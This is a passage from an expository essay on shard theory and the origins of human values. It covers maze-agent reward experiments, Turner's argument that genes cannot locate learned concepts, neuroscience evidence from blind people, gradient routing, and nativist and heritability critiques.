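A more direct test is to give many agents different rewards and compare them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that navigated mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red diamond. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included some colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

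The agents chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

For 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The agents' preferences reflected their whole training history, not only the latest goal. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

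Brown and Young's mathematical model reproduces these effects. In a simplified version, an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. All values start at 0. Training on a goal raises its score to a fixed target, say 2, and splits the increase equally between its colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
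| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already scores 1 because it is red. That is 1 point short of the target, so "red" and "cross" gain half a point each. If the agent later chooses between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the scores are 1 and 0.5, and it picks the diamond about 62% of the time, even though its latest rewards all came from crosses. Someone who had seen only the second stage of training would find this preference hard to explain and might assume it was built in.

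What an agent came to value depended on the design of its network as well as its reward history. Most agents generalised more by shape than by colour, an inductive bias of the type of network that Brown and Young used.

These results support the claim that values depend on past rewards. They fit less well with the idea that values are strongly contextual, because a single score for each object predicted most choices, whatever the alternative was. The mazes may have been too similar to reveal differences between contexts. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda from the same project, lists shard theory among the informal theories that researchers could formalise and test this way, so the theory itself has not yet been properly tested.

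### Objections

Critics complain that shard theory makes few sharp predictions. Almost any set of values is possible given a suitable history of rewards, and nobody has a full record of a person's rewards. When a reader asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, its proponents replied that the best way to challenge it is to test its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if it consisted largely of specialised modules that evolved for particular tasks. That is a fair answer, but it means that evidence about people's values will seldom show whether the theory is right.

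Networks may also not contain separate shards. Each reward might slightly adjust one large circuit that handles everything, and then describing shards would add little to saying that the network learned from reward. The maze agent provides some evidence against this, since the researchers could alter its two main tendencies separately, but it is a small network and a human brain may be organised differently.

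A June 2024 critique titled *Shard Theory* compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. The writer thinks the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but objects that it neglects top-down influences, meaning the effects of general beliefs and goals on particular responses. These could make value learning less local than shard theory suggests. For example, someone who becomes convinced that eating animals is wrong may lose interest in dozens of dishes at once, without being punished for eating each one.

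Filan raised this case with Pope on AXRP. Filan is vegan and rejects dishes on a menu on principle, not because of their taste. Pope replied that thoughts can be part of the context that activates a shard, so thinking about ethics can activate different shards from looking at food. Pope also thinks that people learn internal assessors that reward or discourage their own thoughts. In a comparable case, researchers trained a classifier on 200 examples to recognise positive language, then used it to steer a language model towards positive text.

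This reply brings top-down control into the theory, but if learned thoughts can supply both the context and the reward, an outside observer can no longer work out what someone's values should be from the rewards they have visibly received. Udell admits a related gap. People seem to get better over their lives at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment, but a crude, hardcoded system of credit assignment should not improve in this way.

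Others object that little in the theory is new. Researchers had already described much of it in predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its own input, and in models of the mind as many competing agents. Bidding also has a precedent in work on the lamprey, a jawless fish. Different regions of its brain promote different actions, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest one control the muscles. This objection affects how much credit the theory deserves more than whether it is true. If anything, it is encouraging that others reached similar conclusions independently.

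### A larger role for language

Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, accepts much of shard theory but gives reward a smaller role. In Millidge's account, human values are mainly concepts that people absorb from language and culture through self-supervised learning. For example, a child hears adults call some acts kind and others cruel, and learns to predict which word they will use. The child therefore has a detailed concept of kindness before caring much about it.

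Millidge's reason is that basic rewards are strong but narrow. They train people well to find food and avoid pain, but offer little guidance once those needs are met. Millidge suggests that people then use their world model to work out what they *should* do, and that the answer comes largely from their culture. The cortex also sends signals to the brain's reward areas, so a learned concept can begin to produce rewards of its own. The same connections let people override cruder reactions, for example when they recognise that a snake is only a photograph.

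On this view, a value can also spread without any reward for it. If people constantly hear two political ideas together, their brains come to represent the ideas as similar, and approval of one carries over to the other even without a logical connection. This would make Pope and Turner's sunflower effect less absurd. If a culture's stories always linked sunflowers with humility, people might become a little timid among sunflowers even if nobody had ever been rewarded for it.

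Millidge calls the account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, but it explains one piece of evidence at least as well as the original theory does. Pope points out that blind people have much the same values as sighted people despite very different sensory input, and concludes that values are surprisingly easy to learn from varied data. But blind children hear the same language as everyone else, and language is the most important input on Millidge's account. They also have the same kinds of genes as sighted children, so a nativist can explain the evidence too.

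## The argument that genes cannot point to learned concepts

Turner published the argument about genes and learned concepts in July 2022, two months before shard theory was published. It starts with a team that wants to build an AI that values trees. After training, the AI will have some concept of a tree, so the team might write a program that reads the AI's world model and counts the trees in it. But the team has to write the program before training, when the concept does not yet exist and nobody can tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

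Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle with a child who will later understand death, and calls this "information inaccessibility". Genes cannot locate the concepts a brain learns because they contain no information about where or how a particular brain will store them.

### From learned concepts to missing circuits

The argument has five steps:

1. People learn abstract concepts, such as death, during their lives.
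2. Nothing fixes in advance where in the brain a learned concept will form, or which pattern of activity will represent it.
3. A hardwired circuit that responds to a concept must read a known pattern from a known place.
4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and does not fire otherwise.
5. So genes cannot directly attach fear to the thought of death.

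By the same reasoning, Turner infers in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that no hardcoded circuit detects when someone is thinking about their family, considering cheating on a partner, seeking power, or judging that another person has higher status. He also infers that genes can't specify a circuit that recognises a sunk cost (money or effort already spent that can't be recovered) and then makes the person put in more.

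The argument is only about what genes specify directly. Turner accepts that genes help to determine the whole adult brain, including its concepts, much as a programmer determines a trained network by choosing its learning algorithm and data. For example, nearly everyone's visual cortex develops cells that respond to edges. Turner would not say that genes directly specify these cells if they form because detecting edges is useful for seeing. Likewise, if people reliably learn to be swayed by sunk costs, the bias comes from the genome and the environment together, not from a genetically specified sunk-cost circuit.

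The argument also allows genes to connect circuits to the senses, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, and so are the taste buds. Genes could therefore build a circuit that takes input from the retina, detects cute faces and releases reward. The baby's sugar circuit and the mouse's flight from the disc are also consistent with Turner's argument.

### Three possibilities and a changing estimate

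An appendix to Turner's essay sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI designers can overcome, and the genome has overcome it.
- The genome has overcome it in a way that AI designers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner favours the last of these. If it is right, simple rewards and learning are enough to make people care about family, food and dogs, and AI designers might manage something similar without having to read an AI's concepts.

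One reader of the essay thought that genes probably locate a few concepts, by a method that would stop working in a mind much more capable than ours. Turner pointed out that this could be true even if genes do not locate the vast majority of concepts. The disagreement is then about how many exceptions there are, and which concepts they are.

Turner originally put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at 4%, which allowed for natural selection's enormous number of attempts and for clever solutions that nobody had thought of. Ngo persuaded Turner to raise the estimate to 8%. In the discussion below the essay, Ngo had objected that what one person calls "roundabout methods" another might call direct specification. Lehrman's critique helped to bring the estimate down to 3%, but in October 2024 Turner raised it to 30% because of an experiment on language models that bears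 on whether a concept's location can be settled in advance.

### People born blind

Turner anticipated one objection to the claim that concepts form in unpredictable places. Edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex and shape detectors further along, so the concept of a person might form at a reliable position relative to both. A hardwired circuit could then read from that position.

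Turner answers with the case of people born blind. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should form at a different relative position, and the circuit would read from the wrong place. If people cared about each other because of this circuit, people born blind would not care about others. They do, so Turner concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much. In the discussion, Turner called this point decisive.

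The reasoning is fair, but it depends on a factual claim that researchers had tested 13 years earlier. Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned congenitally blind adults while they listened to stories. Some stories were about a character's beliefs, and others were about physical representations such as photographs, bodily sensations such as hunger, or no people at all. Stories about beliefs activated the same group of regions in blind and sighted adults, and these regions were "similarly localized". This held even for beliefs a character had formed by seeing something.

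The study had only ten blind participants. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) combined it with 16 others, covering 212 people blind from early in life. The tasks ranged from judging voices to feeling plastic casts of faces. When the researchers pooled the blind and sighted participants, they found consistent activity in one area towards the back of the right temporal lobe, but when they tested directly for overlap between the two groups, they found none. Arioli and colleagues attribute this to the small number of studies, and most of the individual studies did report some overlap.

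Children show a similar pattern. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) compared 17 blind children and teenagers with 114 sighted ones. The brain regions for thinking about minds responded to the same kinds of story in both groups, but more weakly in the blind children, who also did slightly worse on questions about what characters believed and wanted. Sight seems to help these regions develop but does not seem to be necessary.

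Turner was right that blindness changes the visual cortex. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes visual areas that respond to spoken language, arithmetic and demanding tasks in people born blind. But it also finds that much of the usual layout survives. When blind people explore faces and scenes by touch, they activate the areas that respond to seen faces and scenes in sighted people. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) reports a study in which congenitally blind adults learned to recognise faces from sounds that encoded the faces' shapes. After training, these faces activated part of the fusiform gyrus more than other objects did. Sighted people have a face area there, and its position varies little from one sighted adult to another.

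Neuroscientists disagree about how far the cortex can change its functions. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that it can never take on unrelated functions, even early in development. The hardest case for their view is a series of experiments that redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed patches of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does, and the animals used it to detect light. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a signal is a general ability that auditory cortex already has. Xiao and colleagues doubt that existing abilities can explain the responses to language and arithmetic in blind people's visual cortex.

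This evidence undermines Turner's argument from blindness, because the brain regions for thinking about other people seem to be in much the same place in blind and sighted people. But it does not show that genes determine their position. MIT News noted of the 2009 study that the shared layout might instead come from other experience, such as language. A region on a brain scan also contains millions of nerve cells. A circuit that responded to the region's total activity might detect that someone is thinking about another mind, but it could hardly distinguish a suspicion of cheating from a guess about what a friend wants for lunch. To do that, it would need to match the detailed pattern of activity, and so far nobody has shown that such patterns are the same from one person to the next.

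### Finding a concept by its examples

Genes may not need to specify the pattern. One reader proposed a deliberately silly scheme in which the genome encodes ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, a search finds the cell that responds most strongly to the pictures and connects it to a reward circuit. A more realistic version would replace the pictures with a few simple cues. The brain's concept of a tree should become active when those cues are present, whatever form it takes and wherever it is.

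As a simplified case, suppose that a thousand cells represent a concept by a pattern of activity that differs at random from person to person. A circuit scores 1 if its connections match the pattern perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Connections that genes fixed in advance would typically score within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, of zero for a given person, so they would be useless.

Now suppose that the connections start out blank and that a built-in detector responds to a cue. Each time it does, the circuit strengthens its connections from whichever cells are active. On every such occasion the concept's pattern is present, along with unrelated activity three times as strong, which varies at random. Over k occasions the unrelated activity averages out, and the match becomes about

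1/√(1 + 9/k).

| Occasions with the cue | Match with the concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

After a hundred occasions, the circuit would respond well to the concept even without the cue, although the genes did not specify where the brain would represent the concept. This contradicts the claim that a hardwired circuit must read from a place known in advance. But the calculation assumes that everything else in the brain varies independently of the cue. If a child sees dead animals only when an adult is upset, the circuit will learn to respond to the adult's distress as well as to death.

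The reader thought genes could locate even the concept of death in this way, because death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and other creatures can't do anything once they die. Turner replied that several of these clues are abstract concepts that genes would first have to locate. Turner also compared such schemes to AI alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute but that usually fail when tried.

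Pope objected that human concepts vary too much. Different cultures have very different ideas of death, and children often need to be told that a dead person is not just asleep or far away. The reader answered that the cues need only pick out what these ideas have in common. For example, even people who believe in ghosts expect a dead lion to stop attacking them.

Turner and Pope accept that genes can use sensory cues. Another reader suggested that the brain might identify family members by storing the faces it sees most often in early childhood. Turner agreed that genes could arrange this but denied that it would locate the concept of family in the child's world model. These are different things, because a circuit that recognises a grandmother's face will respond when she walks in, but not necessarily when the child wonders how she is. To respond to the thought as well, the circuit would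 have to learn from the occasions when she was present, as in the calculation.

The experiment that changed Turner's mind did something comparable in a language model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024), which Turner co-authored, describes a way to control which parts of a network can learn from which data. Normally, each prediction error leads to small corrections throughout a network. The researchers multiplied these corrections by 1 in some places and by 0 in others, depending on the data, so that certain examples could change only a chosen part.

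They trained a model with 303 million weights on ordinary educational text. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the corrections for all but one of the numbers that carry information between the model's middle layers. After training, the word most closely associated with that number was "California", followed by variants of the word and then related names such as Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, although they had not treated those words specially. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

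So a designer can choose in advance where a concept will form, if the program can recognise a few examples of it. The recognition can be simple, since the program only had to match a word. In another experiment, the researchers separated an agent's tendencies to seek two kinds of object, even when only 1% of its training data had labels. A brain might do something similar if, say, a built-in face detector restricted learning to one patch of cortex whenever a face was in view. Turner thinks this is possible but is not sure that brains do it.

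In a discussion of *Gradient routing*, one of the researchers said that it seems too late to use the method for such purposes once a model has "settled on" its ways of representing concepts. If brains are similar, the built-in cue would have to be present while the concept is forming. That is plausible for faces, which babies see from the first day, but less so for death, which many children encounter only after they have learned a good deal about living things.

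### Older circuits and bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and responses to danger long before the cortex evolved. Kulveit argues that when it evolved, these older systems sent it signals about the state of the body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. The cortex learns to predict its inputs, including these signals, so its concepts are connected to the older systems from the beginning, and genes do not have to find those concepts afterwards.

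When an animal meets a lion, an older circuit reacts to the sudden movement and the roar by speeding up the heart. Meanwhile, the cortex learns to recognise lions and learns that a fast heartbeat follows. Later, just thinking of a lion leads the cortex to predict a fast heartbeat, and this prediction can set off the older circuit. The circuit only has to receive predictions about the heart, which can arrive by a fixed route whatever thought produced them, so it needs no access to the lion concept itself.

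Kulveit suggests that anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing the body's response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older systems, but asked for evidence that they give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's exercise shows that an adult's thoughts can produce bodily fear, but it isn't evidence of that access, because an adult has had years to learn what weapons do.

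Still, the objection weakens the argument a good deal, because it explains how inherited reactions could become attached to concepts even though those concepts are learned and their locations are unpredictable. Genes would fix the reaction, and experience would determine which concepts trigger it. In an earlier exchange, Turner had doubted that bodily signals make love of family any easier to explain. That seems too pessimistic, since the same few people regularly feed, warm and calm a baby, but Kulveit did not work out the details.

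### Snakes and death

Fear of snakes is comparatively easy for genes to specify, because a snake has a distinctive shape that a circuit connected to the retina could in principle detect. On another view, people inherit only a tendency to attend more to snake-like shapes, which makes them learn to fear snakes more readily than other things. Turner's argument is compatible with both possibilities.

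But people also fear snakes they cannot see. A camper who hears that there is a snake in the tent will be afraid before looking, and a shape detector cannot respond to a sentence. Learning must have connected the concept of a snake to the fear, perhaps in the way Kulveit describes. Genes may still be the main reason so many people fear snakes, even though nobody inherits a connection between the concept of a snake and fear.

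Death has no distinctive shape, and a dead animal can look much like a sleeping one. People also cannot learn from their own deaths, so any bodily fear must come from things that accompany death, such as pain, suffocation or the sight of a corpse. Pope also offers an explanation that does not require a special fear of death. People would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal because they can foresee how it would interfere with everything they want to do, even though evolution cannot have prepared them for this. Death would interfere even more, so the same foresight could explain why people fear it. The reader who proposed locating death by examples conceded that the fear might come from other fears in this way, but thought that some of those were also abstract enough to need an explanation.

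Small children often put themselves in danger without apparent fear of dying. Pope takes this as evidence against a hardcoded aversion to death, while the reader takes it as a sign that they have not yet formed the concept of death. A better test would be whether children begin to fear death as soon as they understand it or, as Pope expects, only as they come to see what they would lose.

Turner's argument makes it unlikely that genes connect fear or reward to abstract concepts by fixed wiring. But genes could still reach those concepts through a circuit that learns where they are. The stronger claim that genes do not specify human values doesn't follow. In the imaginary songbird, no inherited circuit contains the song, yet the genes determine what the bird will sing. Turner and Pope do not make the stronger claim. Pope denied arguing for "some extreme form of blank-slatism" and said the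 aim was to find out how the genome achieves what it evidently does.

Turner infers that the hardcoded machinery is fairly simple. That may be right, but simple machinery can still have a large and specific influence. *The heritability of human values*, a nativist critique of shard theory, objects that genes need not scan the brain. In the discussion of that critique, one commenter guessed that describing the inherited reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions.

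One of Turner's readers proposed dropping the word "directly" and measuring influence instead. In this proposal, f(g, e) is the brain of a person with genome g and environment e, and h picks out one feature of that brain, such as how much the person cares about status. The question is then whether h(f(g, e)) changes more when g varies or when e does. For the songbird's tune, the genes matter far more than the neighbours. Nobody knows the answer for most human values, and we can't work it out from an argument about wiring.

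## The nativist case: built-in concepts and heritable values

Nativists have other arguments that do not depend on tracing circuits. One is about what a mind must already contain before it can want anything. Another uses comparisons between relatives to see how far people's values vary with their genes.

### Why experience does not say what to want

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett study the mind as a product of natural selection. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (2005), they wanted an argument for innate ideas that would not stall as the dispute over language had. Noam Chomsky had argued that the speech children hear contains too little information to determine the grammar they learn. Sceptics could always answer that speech does contain the grammar, and that some undiscovered general learner might extract it. Tooby and colleagues therefore looked for something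 that is not in the input at all, and chose value.

The nativist case starts from the fact that animals choose well far more often than they would by chance. They eat food rather than gravel, and feed their young rather than eating them. To do this, they must rank some outcomes above others, and their senses do not provide this ranking. The same baby may be something to care for, food, a host or an obstacle, depending on which creature finds it. A learner that only finds patterns in its input could predict everything the baby will do and still have no reason to feed it. This argument extends David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

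A brain also needs different standards of value for different kinds of things, such as flavour for food and kindness for friends. And it has to be able to identify the things it values or avoids. To prefer being far from snakes, for example, it must distinguish snakes from other things. Tooby and colleagues count whatever does this as a concept of a snake, though a skeletal one. They conclude that evolution had to supply concepts along with motivations.

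Shard theory is compatible with much of this, since it already includes a hardcoded circuit that rewards sugar. Tooby and colleagues think the only real dispute is over how large the built-in set is and how it works. To find out, they start with the shortest possible list of built-in values and add to it only when known kinds of learning can't derive some behaviour from the values already listed. For example, animals need no separate motive for walking, because it gets them other things they want, but they do need separate motives for eating and sex, because a good meal and a good mate have to be judged by different criteria. In their experience, the list usually turns out to be surprisingly long.

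So the argument from value rules out a learner with no built-in rewards, but shard theory assumes some built-in rewards. To challenge shard theory, a nativist has to show that simple rewards could not produce some particular value. Tooby and colleagues offer children's fears as an example. Children in American cities often come to fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely cars, stoves or stairs, which are more likely to hurt them. This pattern is hard to explain if children learn fear only from being hurt.

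They also point out that people pursue many goals that others punish them for. Pupils at strict religious schools, for example, often fail to adopt the school's view of sex before marriage. Social approval can't have taught them that, but another built-in reward could have, just as a child who steals biscuits despite being scolded has learned to do so because sugar is rewarding.

Tooby and colleagues also use "innate" more broadly than one might expect, applying it to anything that develops reliably across a species' normal range of environments. By that standard, the belief that water is a liquid is innate, although every child learns it.

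### Whether a crude detector would be enough

Tooby and colleagues do not think that evolution had to supply full adult concepts. They expect it to have used the cheapest machinery that reliably picks out the right object, which they call "minimal sufficient specification". For sexual attraction, this could in principle be one cue that separates males from females and a setting for which of them to pursue. Experience would then fill in the rest. (They think the real criteria are more numerous.)

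Tooby and colleagues explain kinship in the same way. Among our ancestors, a woman nursing a baby was almost always its mother, so a child who saw their own mother nursing a baby had good evidence that the baby was a sibling. Years of living together in childhood were another clue. They think the brain uses these clues to estimate relatedness, and that a high estimate makes people more willing to help the other person and averse to sex with them. The estimate may differ from what the person would say about how the two are related.

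This detector can pick out the object of a motivation, as the argument requires, without containing anything an adult would call the idea of a sister. It is less crude than a sugar detector because, to add up years of living together, a brain must recognise the same person from one year to the next, which requires learned knowledge of faces and voices. The inherited part is then a rule that operates on what the brain has learned.

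Adoption can help show whether the aversion to sex between siblings comes from a rule that responds to clues, such as growing up together, or from a concept of kinship. Unrelated children who grow up together from infancy and know they are unrelated should still feel the aversion if the clues produce it, but not if the concept does.

### Miller's objection about scanning the brain

The argument from value concerns motives that everyone shares. Geoffrey Miller, another evolutionary psychologist, published *The heritability of human values* the month after shard theory appeared, and he relied mainly on differences between people instead. Miller calls shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account, though he grants that no such theory makes the slate completely blank.

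Miller disputes Turner's claim that genes cannot locate a learned concept. Genes can build a heart without needing access to a finished one. A genetic variant that produces a slightly different heart spreads if that heart works better. Miller argues that if genes could build only what they had access to, bodies could not have evolved either.

This is correct about evolution, but Turner's claim is about development. A heart grows in a predictable place among predictable tissues, whereas on Turner's account the concept of death forms in no fixed place and only after a child has learned a good deal. Selection can certainly favour people who avoid dying, but that leaves open what it changed in their brains to make them do so.

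Miller replies that we can't trace how genes build a finger either, and nobody takes this as evidence that genes don't build fingers. Animals also have many features that protect them from death. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. But these features work without any idea of death, which suggests that selection often protects animals without giving them the concept.

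Turner adds that we would hardly notice the cases where selection failed. For example, frogs might come to understand that a certain undercurrent is deadly, although it has no distinctive look, sound or feel. Selection might never make them fear it, and a biologist would see only the many dangers that frogs do avoid.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a population's variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In *Heritability*, Byrnes illustrates this by imagining that everyone in the world had the same genes. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now, so it is highly heritable, while native language would vary just as much, so it is not heritable at all.

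Broad heritability includes every kind of genetic effect. Narrow heritability includes only additive effects, in which a variant changes the trait by the same amount whatever other variants the person has.

Neither definition specifies how the genes produce the difference. Byrnes repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. These children grow up with lower IQ scores, so genes for red hair correlate with low IQ in that society, even though they don't directly affect the brain.

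Reward can make a trait heritable too. Suppose a company invents a new drink, which no gene can refer to. At first, each child's liking for it matches the opinion of whoever happened to mention it. Each time a child has the drink, the liking moves a tenth of the way towards the pleasure the child gets from it, which depends on an inherited sensitivity to sweetness. Suppose also that this pleasure varies among children as much as the first opinions do, and is unrelated to them.

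After n drinks, the first opinion still has a weight of w = 0.9ⁿ, and the pleasure has a weight of 1 − w. The heritability of the liking is then

H² = (1 − w)² / ((1 − w)² + w²).

| Drinks so far | Weight of first opinion | Heritability of the liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 78% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 98% |

The liking becomes almost entirely heritable, even though every child learned it. In real life, chance events would keep adding differences, and the figure would stay well below 98%. If all the children had the same sensitivity to sweetness, heritability would be zero throughout, although the same inherited circuit would be working in the same way. Heritability therefore can't be used to detect the built-in motives that everyone shares, which are the ones Tooby and colleagues care about.

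### How well Miller's figures hold up

Miller's broadest figure is an average heritability of 0.49, from a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The traits ranged from social values to metabolism, so this is not an estimate for values in particular. In another meta-analysis, heritability was about 0.40 for the five main personality traits, which Miller treats as differences in what people find rewarding.

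Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Let A be the proportion of variance due to additive genetic effects and C the proportion due to the upbringing that siblings share. The expected correlations are then

identical twins: A + C
fraternal twins: A/2 + C.

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, A is 0.50 and C is zero. The method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike just because they know the twins are identical. Studies of parents who are mistaken about which kind of twins they have generally support this assumption.

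Byrnes agrees that twin studies attribute about half the variance in most adult traits to genes. But estimates based on people's DNA can be 5% or lower. The essay *Missing Heritability* recounts that early searches for single genes with large effects on intelligence, depression or crime mostly failed. Researchers then searched the whole genome for variants that might each explain 0.1% or even 0.01% of the differences between people. These searches need samples of tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

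For height and probably IQ, Byrnes attributes most of the gap to the limits of these DNA studies, such as difficulty detecting rare variants. For personality and mental health, Byrnes suspects that many effects depend on combinations of genes. Fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of their pairs of genes. If genes explain half the variance in a trait, entirely through pairs, and upbringing explains none, identical twins will correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at about 0.125. The formulas then overstate the influence of genes (A = 0.75) and make that of upbringing negative (C = −0.25).

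Miller, by contrast, considers additive effects by far the most important for behaviour, and notes that they seemed sufficient for 69% of the traits in the 2015 meta-analysis. Genes matter on either view, but Miller also expects AI systems to be able to predict people's values from their genomes, and adding up the effects of single variants will not work well if combinations matter a great deal. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against arguing over "the" heritability of a trait as if evolution had fixed a number for it.

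Miller's claim that upbringing has little effect needs some exceptions. Byrnes cites studies in which upbringing strongly influenced people's religious affiliation and political party, though not how liberal or conservative they were. Miller also counts culture as part of the upbringing that twin studies measure. As one commenter pointed out, these studies nearly always take place within a single culture, so they can't detect influences that everyone in that culture shares.

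Miller argues that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, heritability should fall as children gain experience. The evidence is mixed. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, but intelligence is an ability, not a value. Miller also cites a rise in the heritability of helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. For personality, however, the meta-analysis that Miller cites found small decreases with age.

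Miller also cites evidence that genes affect the cortex as well as the older parts of the brain. Genes influence the connections among 39 cortical regions and the distribution of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. More than 80% of genes are active in at least one of 190 brain structures, but this shows only that brain cells use these genes, perhaps just to stay alive. The findings about connections are more relevant, but they concern links between regions, whereas shard theory assumes only that the fine wiring within a region starts out random.

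### Learning settings and inherited rewards

Shard theory's proponents did not see these figures as a problem. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half the variance in a typical trait, including values, and saw no reason for everyone to have the same reward circuits. People have bred foxes for tameness, which was possible only because foxes already differed genetically, and Pope thought they differed partly in what they found rewarding.

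Turner had already answered a similar objection with the example of mathematical ability. It is heritable, but our ancestors had no use for algebra, so selection is unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Turner suggests that some people inherit better learning settings in the regions that usually handle mathematics, or slightly different rules for the initial, largely random wiring there. Biases could be heritable in the same way.

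This shows that a trait can be heritable without being hardcoded, but the explanation works better for abilities than for values. Differences in learning rate may explain why some people are better at algebra than others, but they don't obviously explain why only some people want strict leaders.

Byrnes's reply addresses that case more directly. Suppose Alice inherits a reward system that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, so she isn't an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and she finds such ideas appealing when she comes across them. Many people go through something similar with other ideas, so their values increasingly reflect their inherited rewards as they get older. Heritability then rises with age, as it did with the drink.

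Byrnes shows how inherited rewards could make political values heritable, but admits not knowing what kind of innate reward could predispose someone to authoritarianism. Until somebody proposes one, this is only a possible explanation.

Some heritable traits, such as sexual jealousy or a style of parenting, appear only at a certain stage of life, and Miller thinks shard theory can't explain them. Byrnes answers that the reward system changes as the body develops, most obviously at puberty. Turner likewise sees nothing in shard theory that prevents reward circuits from differing between the sexes or becoming active at different ages.

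Byrnes also accepts that genes specify most or all of the cortex's large-scale wiring, and compares this to the architecture of an artificial network whose weights are still random. This wiring gives the learner an inductive bias but no knowledge. If people's large-scale wiring differs for genetic reasons, they may learn different things from the same experience.

If the cortex did not start out locally random, Turner would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found and would rely less on shard theory's account of how values form.

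### Evidence that could separate the views

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. Miller thinks that genes leave out information that a normal environment reliably supplies, and compares the brain to the lungs, which need oxygen to grow properly. It would be odd to say that lungs learn their structure from the air. But lungs grow badly in the wrong gases, whereas a child who grows up hearing a different language learns it well. Values are more like a language if an unusual upbringing leaves people with different but equally coherent values, and more like lungs if it leaves the usual values weak or damaged.

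People's first response to a new situation is also evidence of how genes influence their attitudes. If genes make someone favour authoritarian ideas only through reward, that person should first have to encounter such ideas and find them satisfying. Relatives with similar genes should then differ if only one of them has encountered the ideas. If genes specify the attitude more directly, the relatives should show it even in situations new to all of them.

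Byrnes's account also predicts that upbringing should influence values much more when they involve unusual options than when they involve options everybody tries. By adulthood, people have had some 200,000 hours to try being dishonest or vain, and have kept whatever suited them. But few people try needlework, or living in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, unless someone introduces them to it.

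The rise in heritability with age should depend on experience if inherited rewards cause it, and on age alone if brain maturation does. Carruthers considers maturation and learning extremely hard to separate at present, since the two usually happen together. Researchers could compare twins of the same age with different amounts of experience in something, such as voting or investing. But people partly choose their experiences, and their genes influence the choice. A fair test would need an outside event, such as a change in the voting age, to determine who gets the experience.

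## Built-in detectors that supply training signals

Genes can shape what an animal learns without specifying the result, and Byrnes has proposed how they do this in the brain. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. In his account, the Steering Subsystem contains inherited detectors for things that mattered to an animal's ancestors, such as predators, food and faces. A detector can trigger a behaviour directly, or it can supply the correct answers that the Learning Subsystem learns from.

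### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

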